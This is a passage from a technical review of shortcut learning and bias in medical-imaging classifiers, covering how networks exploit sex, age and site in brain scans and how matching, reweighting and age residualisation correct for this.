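Achara and colleagues, whose networks recognised sex and race in brain scans, also tested whether Alzheimer's classifiers would use these traits. From ADNI, they built training sets in which most patients came from one group and most controls from the other, and test sets with the opposite pattern. They made two of these biased versions for sex and one for race. For comparison, they built baseline sets with the same share of patients, but with similar proportions of each group in the training and test data. They trained two networks on each training set, the convolutional network ResNet50 and SwinTransformer, which relates patches of the scan to one another.

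Compared with the baseline, accuracy generally rose for combinations of group and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for rare ones. Overall performance clearly dropped in the sex experiments, more for patients than for controls. The odds formula predicts this pattern. If most women in the training set are healthy, being female lowers the estimated odds of disease, so the network correctly classifies more healthy women but misses more female patients. But a network could also miss female patients because it had seen too few of them to learn how the disease looks in women.

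To distinguish these explanations, Achara and colleagues examined which parts of the brain the networks used. They applied Grad-CAM, which maps the areas of an image that most increased a network's score, and ranked the regions of a brain atlas by importance in each scan. They averaged these ranks over the test set for the baseline classifier, the biased classifier and a network trained to recognise sex or race. They then subtracted the baseline's ranks from those of the other two and correlated the differences. A high correlation means that bias in the training data moved the classifier towards regions used to recognise sex or race.

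| Training data | Rank correlation, ResNet50 | Rank correlation, SwinTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, first biased version | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Sex, second biased version | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Race | 0.32 | 0.08 |

These correlations are inflated because both differences subtract the same baseline. The subtraction alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 if the three sets of ranks were unrelated and equally spread out. Achara and colleagues ran a permutation test to account for this. The result was significant with both networks for the first sex-biased version, but with neither for the second. It was also significant for race with SwinTransformer, but that correlation was close to zero. The maps therefore support a sex shortcut in one of the two sex-biased versions and provide little evidence of a race shortcut.

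The race experiment was also a weaker test because ADNI had only 85 Black participants with usable scans, too few to create as large an imbalance as for sex or to build a second biased version. Accuracy fell less in this experiment, and Achara and colleagues suggest that SwinTransformer may have been trained on too few Black patients to recognise the disease in them.

### Comparing attribution maps with OSCAR

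*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) developed this comparison into a method called OSCAR. It uses the same three networks: a classifier trained on balanced data, the suspect classifier, and a network that predicts sex. OSCAR divides each attribution map into regions, ranks them by importance, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. This gives one list of ranks per network, R<sub>balanced</sub>, R<sub>suspect</sub> and R<sub>sex</sub>.

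OSCAR then uses linear regression to predict R<sub>suspect</sub> from R<sub>balanced</sub>, and R<sub>sex</sub> from R<sub>balanced</sub>. It correlates what the two regressions fail to predict:

ρ = Corr(e<sub>suspect</sub>, e<sub>sex</sub>), where e is the observed rank minus the predicted rank.

This partial correlation should be near zero if the suspect classifier and the sex network have nothing in common beyond what each shares with the balanced classifier. Regression therefore avoids the correlation that subtracting the same baseline from both would create.

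For the test on ADNI scans, the training sets contained these numbers of people:

| Training set | Female controls | Male controls | Female patients | Male patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 86 | 88 | 57 | 72 |
| Biased | 174 | 4 | 2 | 140 |

In the biased set, being male multiplies the odds of disease by about 44, and being female divides them by about 69. Sex alone would give the right diagnosis for 98% of the people in that set. Across 95 brain regions, the partial correlation was 0.89. On a matched test set, the biased classifier's lowest accuracy for any group was below the balanced classifier's. The gap was larger in parallel experiments with face photographs and chest X-rays.

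Achara and colleagues also trained probes to predict sex from the classifiers' representations. The probe's AUROC was 79% for the biased classifier and 76% for the balanced one. Balancing the data had changed how the classifier made its diagnoses, but the probe results alone would not have shown this, because the representation still contained almost as much information about sex.

A high partial correlation does not prove that a classifier uses a shortcut, because the same region can contain signs of both sex and disease. The sex network, for example, relied partly on the medial temporal lobe, which Alzheimer's affects early. That network identified sex correctly for only 79% of people, so its map is a rough guide to where sex shows in the brain. OSCAR also needs a reasonably balanced training set for comparison, which is hard to assemble when one group has few patients.

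Researchers can also use the maps to make the network give less weight to regions linked to the shortcut when it makes a prediction. With ResNet50, this raised accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy from 21% to 75% for face photographs, but only from 26% to 30% for chest X-rays. Achara and colleagues did not test this correction on brain scans.

### Shortcuts in ordinary datasets

An experiment with 4 male and 174 female controls shows that a network can learn to use sex as a shortcut, but few real studies are so unbalanced. *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis* (Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) examined a Parkinson's classifier trained on a real collection of T1-weighted scans from 426 patients and 409 healthy people at nine sites.

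Earlier work on Parkinson's classifiers, such as *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, used probes to look for sex, scanner and site. Vigneshwaran and colleagues instead estimated how well their classifier would have done without this information. They trained a causal generative model of how site and sex affect the values in the classifier's penultimate layer. The model produces counterfactual values with the influence of site or sex removed, and the classifier's last layer makes its diagnosis from them.

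These counterfactuals have to keep everything else about the person the same. In an earlier paper, Vigneshwaran, Wilms and colleagues explain that when the data have many variables, this requires models that can run in both directions, such as normalising flows. A normalising flow converts a data point into simple random noise through steps it can reverse exactly. Running it forwards with a person's actual site and backwards with a different one changes what depends on the site and preserves the rest.

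Removing information about site lowered the classifier's AUROC for Parkinson's from 74% to 65%, a loss of more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Removing information about sex changed the AUROC by only 0.4 points. Vigneshwaran and colleagues conclude that the classifier used site, but not sex, as a shortcut.

The result for sex depends on how completely the model removed information about it. In the OSCAR experiments, deleting the single direction in the representation that best predicted sex hardly changed the diagnoses, even for a classifier trained on data in which sex nearly determined the label. A generative model should be able to remove more complicated traces of sex than a single direction, but a small effect could still mean that some traces remained. For site, the measured effect could be too large if the model also removed some genuine signs of Parkinson's.

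Sex did turn out to be a shortcut in a study of binge drinking. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from the brain scans of UK Biobank participants. It was right 60.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But sex and binge drinking had a correlation of about 0.23. If the sample were evenly split on both, answering by sex alone would be right just over 61% of the time, so the network's accuracy may not reflect any effect of drinking on the brain.

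Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, divides the variation in each layer of a network among 30 recorded characteristics and the outcome, here binge drinking. Sex accounted for more of the variation in the final score than anything else, and binge drinking added almost nothing to it. But ICON assigns any shared variation to the stronger contributor, so it could miss a weak sign of drinking. The researchers therefore retrained the network on a subset of people in which sex no longer predicted drinking, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. The smaller training set may explain part of the drop, but most of the apparent signal had come from sex.

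For age, the most direct evidence from ordinary data comes from photographs of the retina. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) studied glaucoma, an eye disease that becomes more common with age. In the dataset it used, PAPILA, the healthy participants are younger than the patients. Three pretrained networks turned the photographs into representations, and a simple classifier diagnosed glaucoma from them. Deleting the directions that encode age and sex reduced the classifier's AUROC by 3 to 9 points.

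That loss could mean that the classifier was using age as a shortcut, or that glaucoma and ageing change the eye in similar ways, so that deleting age also deletes signs of disease. To find out which, Sharma paired 79 diseased eyes with healthy eyes from people of about the same age, then retrained the classifier on these pairs. Because age no longer predicts the diagnosis in matched pairs, deleting it should worsen performance only if the disease and ageing overlap. The loss disappeared for all three networks, although 79 pairs are too few to rule out a small overlap. The classifiers still achieved an AUROC of 72% to 80% on the matched eyes, so they had also learned real signs of glaucoma.

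Training one of the networks further on PAPILA did not change its AUROC for glaucoma, but nearly doubled the correlation between age and the glaucoma score among people with healthy eyes.

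## What happens in other groups and cohorts

Researchers usually test a classifier on people held out from the training cohort. Both groups were recruited and scanned in the same way, so if age predicts the diagnosis in one, it also does in the other. Using age as a shortcut then raises the test score just as detecting a real sign of disease would. The score is a fair estimate for similar people, but another hospital may have younger patients, fewer sick people or a different scanner. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review that was not limited to brain scans, found that specificity fell by up to 24% at outside sites, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most of the tests.

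### Three changes between cohorts

Suppose a classifier detects a share s<sub>a</sub> of the patients of age a and wrongly flags a share f<sub>a</sub> of the healthy people of that age. Its overall sensitivity and specificity are averages over the ages of the patients and the controls:

sensitivity = Σ<sub>a</sub> P(A = a | Y = 1) s<sub>a</sub>

specificity = Σ<sub>a</sub> P(A = a | Y = 0) (1 − f<sub>a</sub>)

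If only the age mix changes, s and f stay the same at each age but get different weights in the averages. A change in prevalence at a given age doesn't change s and f either, but it changes the share of flagged people who are ill. A different scanner can change s and f, because the same brain now gives a different image. The same reasoning applies to sex.

The table applies these formulas to the classifier in the 80/20 example. Among people over 70, the classifier detects 97% of patients and wrongly flags 79% of healthy people. Among younger people, it detects 21% of patients and wrongly flags 3% of healthy people.

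| Cohort | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training: half the people are over 70; 80% of them are ill, against 20% of the rest | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Younger people: only 10% are over 70, with the same prevalence at each age | 45% | 95% | 82% |
| Lower prevalence: half are over 70; 10% of them are ill, against 2% of the rest | 84% | 61% | 62% |
| New scanner: same people as in training, but the disease marker looks half a standard deviation worse in everyone | 87% | 75% | 81% |

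In the younger cohort, accuracy is unchanged, but the classifier misses more than half of the patients, and nearly all of those it misses are 70 or under. In a cohort where 90% of people are over 70, sensitivity would be 95% but specificity would be 45%, so the classifier would wrongly label more than half of the controls as patients.

Lower prevalence mainly produces false alarms among older people. Out of 1,000 people, the classifier would flag about 420, but only about 50 of them would have the disease. Of the other 370, 354 would be over 70. Its probabilities would also be wrong, because it learned from a cohort in which most people over 70 were ill. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that a change in prevalence can make the usual rule of choosing the most probable diagnosis unreliable, because the rule depends on probabilities that match real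 frequencies. Accuracy also depends on prevalence, so researchers cannot compare it directly between a study and a clinic. Castro and colleagues suggest that researchers who know the new prevalence weight the training patients and controls by the ratio of each group's new share to its old one. A single ratio for each diagnosis would not be enough if prevalence had changed more at some ages than at others.

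In the table, the new scanner makes everyone look more ill, so false alarms rise from 18% to 25% of controls. A scanner that made everyone look less ill would cause the classifier to miss more patients. A new scanner could also distort the network's estimate of age, which would add errors that the table leaves out.

Moving a model to a new setting often combines these changes. Castro and colleagues describe a model for outlining brain tumours that was trained on scans of mostly older patients from a 3-tesla research scanner, then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla scanners. The clinics' images differ in quality, and their patients differ in age, brain size and usual tumour types. The disease itself may also look different in the new population. Castro and colleagues consider this impossible to correct without strong assumptions about how it differs.

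### When imbalance did little harm

Having few women or few young people in the training data does not always make a classifier worse for them. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) trained Alzheimer's classifiers on sets of 379 people from ADNI. The sets ranged from no women to all women in steps of 25 percentage points, and 34.1% of the people in each set were patients. One classifier was a convolutional network that used the whole scan, and the other was a logistic regression that used only age, head size and the volumes of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex.

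Each main test set contained 25 people for every combination of sex and diagnosis. In a second test, the classifiers had to distinguish people with mild cognitive impairment who developed Alzheimer's within five years from those who did not.

The proportion of women had no significant effect on the logistic regression, which also had a higher average AUROC than the network. The network tended to improve for both sexes as the proportion of women rose, but only three of its eight trends were statistically significant. All three were in the test on mild cognitive impairment, and two were for men. Petersen and colleagues suggest that the disease may differ in severity between the men and women in ADNI, which could make women more useful as training examples, but they did not test this.

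Most trends were not significant when the training set varied by age instead of sex. With more younger people in the training set, performance improved on younger people and tended to fall on older people.

These results are compatible with the sex shortcut that Achara and colleagues found in ADNI. In a training set of only men or only women, sex cannot predict the diagnosis. Petersen and colleagues changed how many women were in the training set, whereas Achara and colleagues changed how sex was linked to the diagnosis. Together, the studies suggest that this link matters more than the number of people of each sex. But Petersen and colleagues prepared their scans partly with brain atlases built from both sexes, which may have reduced the effect of leaving one sex out.

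### Careful training and equal AUROC

Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023), in *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion using measurements from T1-weighted scans in large collections for Alzheimer's, schizophrenia and autism. Women and girls made up 13% of the autism collection. A baseline network had a higher AUROC for women than for men in Alzheimer's, and the reverse in schizophrenia. It also did worse on people over 80 in the Alzheimer's data, over 35 in the schizophrenia data and under 20 in the autism data. None of these was the smallest age group, so a shortage of examples cannot fully explain the worse performance.

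Wang and colleagues then retrained the network, handling missing and skewed measurements better and searching systematically for the best training settings. The table shows the retrained network's AUROC and the size of the differences between age groups. Cohen's f measures these differences by comparing the spread between groups with the variation between test sets.

| Disorder | AUROC: baseline | AUROC: careful training | Age differences (f): baseline | Age differences (f): careful training |
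|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | 92.4% | 92.4% | 1.12 | 0.47 |
| Schizophrenia | 80.6% | 76.2% | 1.06 | 0.59 |
| Autism | 57.2% | 56.5% | 1.02 | 0.51 |

After retraining, the differences by age, sex and race were no longer statistically significant. The only significant difference left was between the clinical studies in the schizophrenia data. An ensemble of several models had no significant differences and a slightly higher AUROC than the baseline for each disorder.

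The evidence that the gaps shrank is stronger than the evidence that they vanished. Each comparison used only five test sets, too few to rule out a moderate gap. For autism, the AUROC also varied twice as much between test sets after retraining, which could halve f even if the gap between age groups stayed the same. The test and training participants came from the same collections, so the experiment does not show how well the classifiers would perform in a new cohort.

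An equal AUROC in every group can also hide very unequal errors. The classifier in the 80/20 example has an AUROC of 77% both among people over 70 and among younger people, although it misses most of the younger patients and hardly any of the older ones. It ranks people equally well within each age group, but its threshold for "diseased" is in effect stricter for younger people. In a related objection to Wang and colleagues, *Bias in context* (Holm, Petersen and colleagues, 2023) argued that equalising one measure can make another less equal, and that the choice between measures is an ethical one. In *Reply to Holm et al.* (2023), Wang and colleagues agreed that the choice depends on context. They pointed out that they had used several other measures, including some based on error rates, and had claimed only to reduce bias.

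Dsouza, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A4-MR*, found no significant difference in AUROC by age or sex when their model recognised Alzheimer's in ADNI. But when they used a single threshold for everyone, the results differed by age and scanning protocol, and both sensitivity and false alarms changed with the scanner's magnetic field strength. One comparison model had a sensitivity 29.5 points higher for men than for women.

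### Hospital sites in Parkinson's data

Patients and controls often come from different sites, so a classifier could use the site as a shortcut. *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification* examined a network trained on T1-weighted scans from a dataset of 1,880 people, 867 of them patients, at 41 centres. The network correctly diagnosed 74% of the test participants. The researchers then trained a linear probe to recognise sex, site or scanner model from the network's representation.

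This probe identified the correct site out of 41 possibilities 71% of the time, and the correct scanner model out of 19 possibilities 79% of the time. It identified sex correctly 75% of the time, which is 10 percentage points better than always guessing male, since 65% of the test participants were men. It classified 92% of the men correctly but only 45% of the women.

Sex was little use as a shortcut in these data because about 63% of both patients and controls were men. Site was much more useful, because one source, OASIS, contributed only healthy people, while another concentrated on newly diagnosed patients. To estimate how much site contributed, the researchers used mediation analysis, which divides the association between true and predicted diagnosis into a direct part and a part that runs through a third variable. About half of the association ran through the site identified by the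 probe, and about a quarter through the scanner.

These shares are hard to interpret as the size of a shortcut. If nearly everyone at one centre is a patient, a network that detects real signs of Parkinson's will also help a probe guess the centre. Vigneshwaran and colleagues later removed the site information and measured the loss in AUROC, which is stronger evidence that such networks use it. Neither result measures how much performance would drop at a new hospital. The 41-centre study put 80% of each centre's scans in the training set and 20% in the test set, so its test participants all came from sites that were also in the training set.

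### Predicting cognition across ethnic groups

Studies of cognition have much larger samples, but they predict test scores rather than disease and compare ethnic groups rather than ages. Lal Khakpoor, van der Vliet and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Domain Adaptation Mitigates Cross-Ethnicity Prediction Error in Neuroimaging-Based Cognitive Prediction*, used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, which recruited nearly 12,000 American children aged 9 or 10. They trained models on White children and measured how much larger the average error was for African American children.

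They repeated this for 80 sets of brain measurements. The gap was largest for brain structure and for diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along white matter. It was smallest for functional connectivity, which measures how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together. This is discouraging for disease classifiers because most of them use structural scans.

However, predictions from functional connectivity can also be less accurate for some groups. *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity* found generally larger errors for African Americans in two datasets, one of preadolescents and one of adults, when White participants dominated the training data. Training only on African Americans improved predictions for them, but these remained less accurate than those for White participants, so having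 too few African Americans in the training data cannot explain the whole difference.

Lal Khakpoor and colleagues next added between 10 and 100 African American children to the training data. Giving these children extra weight reduced error for other African American children more than simply including them did. The benefit was largest where the original gap was largest and close to zero or negative for functional connectivity.

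eLife published the study with its reviews, and its editors called the evidence for a smaller gap "incomplete". One reviewer noted that the researchers had not reported the errors for White children after the adjustment, so it is unclear whether the gap between the groups narrowed. The most serious objection, from the same reviewer, is that adjusting the model with data from ten children might simply have shifted all its predictions up or down. If average scores differ between the groups, a model trained on one will be off by a roughly constant amount in the other, and a few examples can correct that without the model learning anything new about the brain. This would resemble adjusting a disease classifier for prevalence.

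A second reviewer thought the comparison was too weak, because earlier work had reduced the bias with a balanced sample that included only 90 to 150 African American participants. A third criticised the study for neglecting the unequal environments the children grow up in, which affect both brain development and test scores.

Part of the problem may arise during scanning. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How does machine learning bias in prediction of behavioral phenotypes relate to individual characteristics?*, examined how models' errors in predicting more than 100 behavioural measures related to eight participant characteristics, in three cohorts totalling about 5,500 people. Head motion, head shape and sex or gender were consistently associated with the errors. Movement in the scanner blurs the images, so predictions could be less accurate for a group that moves more, even if its brains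 did not differ from those of other groups.

### Fairness at one hospital and at the next

If one hospital corrects a classifier to make equally many errors in every group, the correction may not hold at another hospital. The best test of this is a study of chest X-rays, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston to recognise three conditions, or the absence of any finding, and tested them on other X-rays from Boston and on five outside datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

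They measured fairness as the difference between groups in the share of ill people the network missed. With ordinary training, this gap reached 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, it was 20 points between people aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Methods that gave more weight to poorly served groups, or removed group information from the representation, could close that gap in Boston with little loss of AUROC.

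Networks with a high AUROC in Boston generally kept their advantage elsewhere, but those that were fair in Boston did not always stay fair. Yang and colleagues correlated each network's fairness gap in Boston with its gap elsewhere, for 16 combinations of diagnosis and group. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so a correction made in Boston would probably have held. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the fairest networks in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and weak in three more.

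One network learned from a Californian dataset to recognise X-rays with no findings. On that dataset, it wrongly cleared ill men and women at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a network for use elsewhere. Over 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and group, the networks whose representations contained the least information about the group had smaller gaps on average than those that had been fairest in Boston. Adversarial training, which removes such information, did best of the methods they compared. The reported p-values, some below 10<sup>−90</sup>, are too small to come from 42 combinations. They seem to be based on the 1,000 resamples of the data, so they overstate the certainty. The finding is still a reason to test adversarial training on brain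 scans, where the signs of age and disease overlap more than they do for a collapsed lung.

### Who bears the errors

In a memory clinic, a classifier that had learned age as a shortcut would make most of its errors on younger patients and healthy older people. The clinic might send a 60-year-old patient home without treatment and refer a healthy 80-year-old for unnecessary tests. A classifier that had learned sex as a shortcut would miss more patients of the sex that was rarer among the training patients and raise more false alarms in the other sex.

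Whether missed disease or false alarms do more harm depends on how the clinic uses the result. Holm and colleagues suggest that a first screening should aim for equal sensitivity across groups, to avoid missing disease in any of them. Before an invasive procedure, false alarms matter more. However, in the chest X-ray study, networks with more equal error rates across groups when identifying X-rays without any finding gave probabilities whose reliability differed more between groups. A doctor therefore could not interpret the same predicted risk in the same way for everyone.

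Clinics may not notice these problems. Castro and colleagues point out that scans in routine use do not come with confirmed diagnoses, which makes errors hard to count. A patient whom the classifier wrongly clears may never have the test that would expose the mistake. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require tests of clinical AI on outside data, and called for hospitals to monitor performance continuously, overall and in each group.

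## Correcting the data before training

The simplest corrections change the training data and leave the network as it is. Researchers can choose patients and controls of the same age, give more weight to rare combinations of age and diagnosis, or subtract the effect of age from each brain measurement. All of these methods can correct only for confounders that have been recorded.

### Matching patients with controls

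Matching means pairing each patient with a control of about the same age and sex and leaving out everyone without a partner, which can discard much of the data. In the 80/20 example, 80 of the 100 patients but only 20 of the 100 controls are over 70. This allows 20 pairs of older people and 20 pairs of younger ones, and leaves 60 patients unused. Patients from ADNI's current phase and controls from the Human Connectome Project's young-adult release would give no pairs.

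Age can still help a classifier separate patients from controls when the two groups have the same average age. Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller (2011), in *Age Correction in Dementia*, selected 79 ADNI controls to match 80 Alzheimer's patients. The average ages were 75.8 and 75.7 years, but the standard deviation was 7.0 years for the patients and 4.9 for the controls. If both sets of ages are normally distributed, a 60-year-old in this sample is about ten times as likely to be a patient as a control. A classifier that can learn curved boundaries could use this difference in spread by labelling the youngest and oldest people as ill.

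Matching also changes who is in the study. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to recognise sex from the scans of 217 people without relying on brain size. To make brain size unrelated to sex, they kept only 117 people for their grey-matter analysis. The classifier trained on this smaller group often did better than the one trained on everyone, although having less training data should have made it worse.

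Snoek and colleagues found that matching raised accuracy because it removed people who were harder to classify. In one simulated dataset, accuracy rose from 59% to 80%. The classifier was wrong about 75% of the people whom matching removed, but only 20% of those it kept. The researchers had picked this dataset out of 1,000 because it showed the effect most strongly, so the size of the increase is not typical.

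They concluded that matching inflates accuracy and advised against it, which seems too sweeping. Accuracy on matched people estimates how well a classifier would do if men and women had equally large brains, and it is misleading only when someone treats it as an estimate for the real population. Researchers can avoid this by training on matched people and also testing on unmatched ones, as Wiersch and colleagues did with their sex classifier.

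### Rebalancing

Rebalancing keeps everyone but changes how much each person counts in training. A person of age a with diagnosis y gets the weight

w(a, y) = P(A = a) P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

Each person's weight is the share of people who would have their age and diagnosis if age and diagnosis were unrelated, divided by the share who actually do. In the 80/20 example, older patients make up 40% of the training set but would make up 25% if the two were unrelated, so each gets a weight of 0.625. Younger patients make up 10%, so each gets a weight of 2.5. Older controls get 2.5 and younger controls get 0.625.

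| Age | Marker | Patients, weighted | Controls, weighted | Odds of disease | Most accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | Present | 35 | 15 | 2.3 | Diseased |
| Over 70 | Absent | 15 | 35 | 0.43 | Healthy |
| 70 or under | Present | 35 | 15 | 2.3 | Diseased |
| 70 or under | Absent | 15 | 35 | 0.43 | Healthy |

The best prediction now follows the marker at both ages. Accuracy on people like those in the training set falls from 80% to 70%, but it no longer depends on the ages of the patients and controls.

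Weighting makes the estimate of what the disease looks like less precise, because a few people count for a lot. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For the 100 patients, it is 100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 64, which is still better than the 40 left after matching. The loss is greater when the imbalance is stronger. In the biased training set that Achara and colleagues used to test OSCAR, which had 140 male and 2 female patients, the same weighting would give an effective sample size of about 8, and the result would depend heavily on whether the two women were typical.

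Rebalancing removes the advantage of diagnosing by age, but it doesn't remove age from the representation. Sex can remain too, which is why Achara and colleagues could still recognise it from the representation of their balanced classifier. Keeping age is useful if ageing also changes the marker, because the network can still learn that a small hippocampus is weaker evidence of disease at 85 than at 65.

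However, the predicted probabilities are now correct only if half of the people at every age are ill. A clinic would have to multiply the predicted odds by the real odds of disease at the patient's age. If 10% of its patients over 70 have the disease, a patient in that group with the marker has odds of 7/3 × 1/9, or a probability of about 21%, not the 70% that the classifier reports.

Instead of using weights, researchers can oversample the rare groups by drawing people from them more than once. Tochadse, Klawohn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating clinical and neuroimaging predictors for cognitive-behavioral therapy outcome in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, which aimed to predict which patients would reach remission after therapy. The study included 119 patients, 90 of whom had structural scans. Women made up 43% of the patients who reached remission and 61% of those who did not.

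They first tried to predict the outcome from age alone and from sex alone. Age did no better than guessing. Sex reached a balanced accuracy of 59%, which was not statistically significant. They corrected for sex anyway, which is sensible because a real link could easily go undetected in a sample this small. They drew men repeatedly until the proportions of men and women were similar in both outcome groups. Given the percentages above, each man who did not reach remission would have to appear about twice.

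Tochadse and colleagues oversampled only the training data. If they had duplicated people before splitting the data, the same man could have ended up in both the training and test sets, and a network could have scored well by memorizing him. Predictions of remission from brain scans had a balanced accuracy of 44% to 56%, which is close to chance. The study therefore cannot show how well the correction worked, because there was no apparent success that sex could have explained.

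### Subtracting the effect of age

Residualising changes the measurements instead of the mix of people. For each measurement j, such as the volume of the hippocampus, researchers fit a straight line to the healthy controls:

x<sub>ij</sub> = α<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> a<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

Here x<sub>ij</sub> is the measurement in person i, a<sub>i</sub> is the person's age, β<sub>j</sub> is the change per year of age, and ε<sub>ij</sub> is what the line does not explain. They then subtract the estimated effect of age from everyone, including the patients:

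x<sub>ij</sub><sup>corrected</sup> = x<sub>ij</sub> − β<sub>j</sub> a<sub>i</sub>

Correcting a new patient's scan requires only the patient's age and the stored slopes, not the diagnosis.

The slope should come from healthy controls because a slope fitted to everyone mixes ageing with disease. Suppose being over 70 lowers a measurement by 1 unit and the disease lowers it by 2. In the 80/20 example, 80% of the older people and 20% of the younger people are ill. The older group's average is therefore 2.2 units lower than the younger group's, but only 1 unit of that difference is due to ageing. The table shows the average measurement in each group, relative to younger controls.

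| | Younger controls | Older controls | Younger patients | Older patients | Gap between all controls and all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 2.6 |
| Slope from controls | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2.0 |
| Slope from everyone | 0 | 1.2 | −2 | −0.8 | 1.3 |

When the age slope is estimated from controls alone, the corrected gap between patients and controls equals the true effect of the disease. Estimating it from everyone makes the correction remove part of that effect too, and older patients then look healthier than younger patients with the same diagnosis.

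The two choices correspond to the two kinds of invariance. Fitting the line to everyone makes the corrected measurement uncorrelated with age in the whole sample, which is a weak form of marginal invariance. Fitting it to controls removes the correlation only among healthy people, and the corrected measurement still predicts age because more of the older people are ill. Snoek and colleagues exclude the second approach from their comparison because they want to know which source of information a classifier uses, and they can't tell when signs of disease still correlate with age. Those signs are worth keeping when the goal is diagnosis.

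Dukart and colleagues applied the controls-only correction to dementia. They measured grey matter at each point of the brain and trained a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Without correction, the classifier was right 83.0% of the time, and the patients it missed were significantly younger than the controls it wrongly labelled as ill. With correction, it was right 85.0% of the time and the age difference disappeared.

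Correcting for age reduced the number of errors among 159 people from 27 to 24. Over 60 random divisions of the data, average accuracy rose from 81.9% to 83.2%. Dukart and colleagues reported this increase as significant, but their test treated the 60 divisions as independent although they all used the same people. More importantly, the patients and controls already had the same average age. The experiment therefore shows that correcting for age can make the signs of disease easier to detect, but it hardly tests whether the correction stops a classifier from using age as a shortcut.

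In a second analysis, Dukart and colleagues compared the 25 youngest and the 25 oldest patients with all of the controls, whose average age lay in between. Before correction, the youngest patients showed no significant loss of grey matter and the oldest showed extensive loss. After correction, the youngest patients showed the most loss, while the oldest showed loss only in the right hippocampus and at the tip of the right temporal lobe. Comparing each group with controls of its own age gave a similar pattern.

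Hamdan, More and colleagues (2023), in *JULEARN*, repeated the classification with 498 ADNI participants and 68 measurements to demonstrate julearn, their machine-learning library. Their classifier separated controls from people with either mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's. Again, misclassified patients and controls differed in age only without the correction. This was a harder test because the full groups differed significantly in age. But both studies used ADNI, so they do not show that slopes estimated in one cohort work in another.

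The method also needs healthy controls who cover the patients' age range. If all the controls are under 40, the formula still gives a corrected value for a 75-year-old patient, but it does so by extrapolating the rate of brain change seen in young adults. With matching, the problem would be obvious because there would be no control to pair with that patient.

### Fitting the line inside each training fold

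Researchers often estimate accuracy by cross-validation. They divide the data into folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. They must estimate the age slopes from the training folds alone, because a slope estimated from everyone carries information about the test participants into training. This is a form of data leakage, and it usually makes results look too good. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists 17 fields in which researchers had identified leakage, affecting 294 papers.

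With regression, leakage can instead make results look too bad. Suppose a confounder matches the diagnosis almost perfectly. Fitting the line to the whole dataset makes every measurement's correlation with the confounder exactly zero, so its correlation with the diagnosis is almost zero too. If a measurement happens to be slightly higher in patients in the training folds, it must be slightly lower in patients in the test fold to cancel this out. The classifier learns the pattern in the training folds and so misclassifies the test fold.

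Snoek and colleagues tested confounder regression on random numbers, where a classifier should be right 50% of the time. When they fitted the regression to the whole dataset, accuracy fell to 0% with 1,000 measurements and a confounder that matched the label perfectly. Fitting the regression inside the training folds brought accuracy back to 50%. With real scans, the classifier corrected this way recognised sex with an F1 score of about 0.70, compared with up to 0.85 without correction and about 0.8 from brain size alone.

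Dukart and colleagues first estimated the age slopes from the same controls they later classified. They repeated the analysis with slopes estimated from separate people and got a similar gain, from 82.4% to 84.3%, so leakage does not explain their result.

### Curved effects and raw scans

Subtracting a straight-line fit removes only the linear part of an age effect. Suppose that the ventricles of healthy people average 20 ml at age 60, 25 ml at 70, 35 ml at 80 and 50 ml at 90. The best-fitting line rises by 1 ml a year. On average, people aged 60 and 90 are 2.5 ml above the line, and people aged 70 and 80 are 2.5 ml below it. The corrected volumes have zero correlation with age, but a nonlinear classifier could still use them to distinguish people aged 70 and 80 from those aged 60 and 90.

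Dukart and colleagues modelled the effect of age as a straight line because an earlier study of 465 healthy people had found no significant curve in how grey matter changes with age. Researchers can fit a curve instead, as Snoek and colleagues point out, but a flexible curve needs more controls at every age. Even a perfect curve would correct only the average at each age. If healthy people also differ more from one another as they age, someone with an extreme value after correction is still more likely to be old.

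Another limitation is that the regression corrects each measurement separately. Age might also change how two regions relate to each other, and that effect can remain after the correction removes age from each one. A linear classifier can make little use of such patterns, but neural networks are good at finding them.

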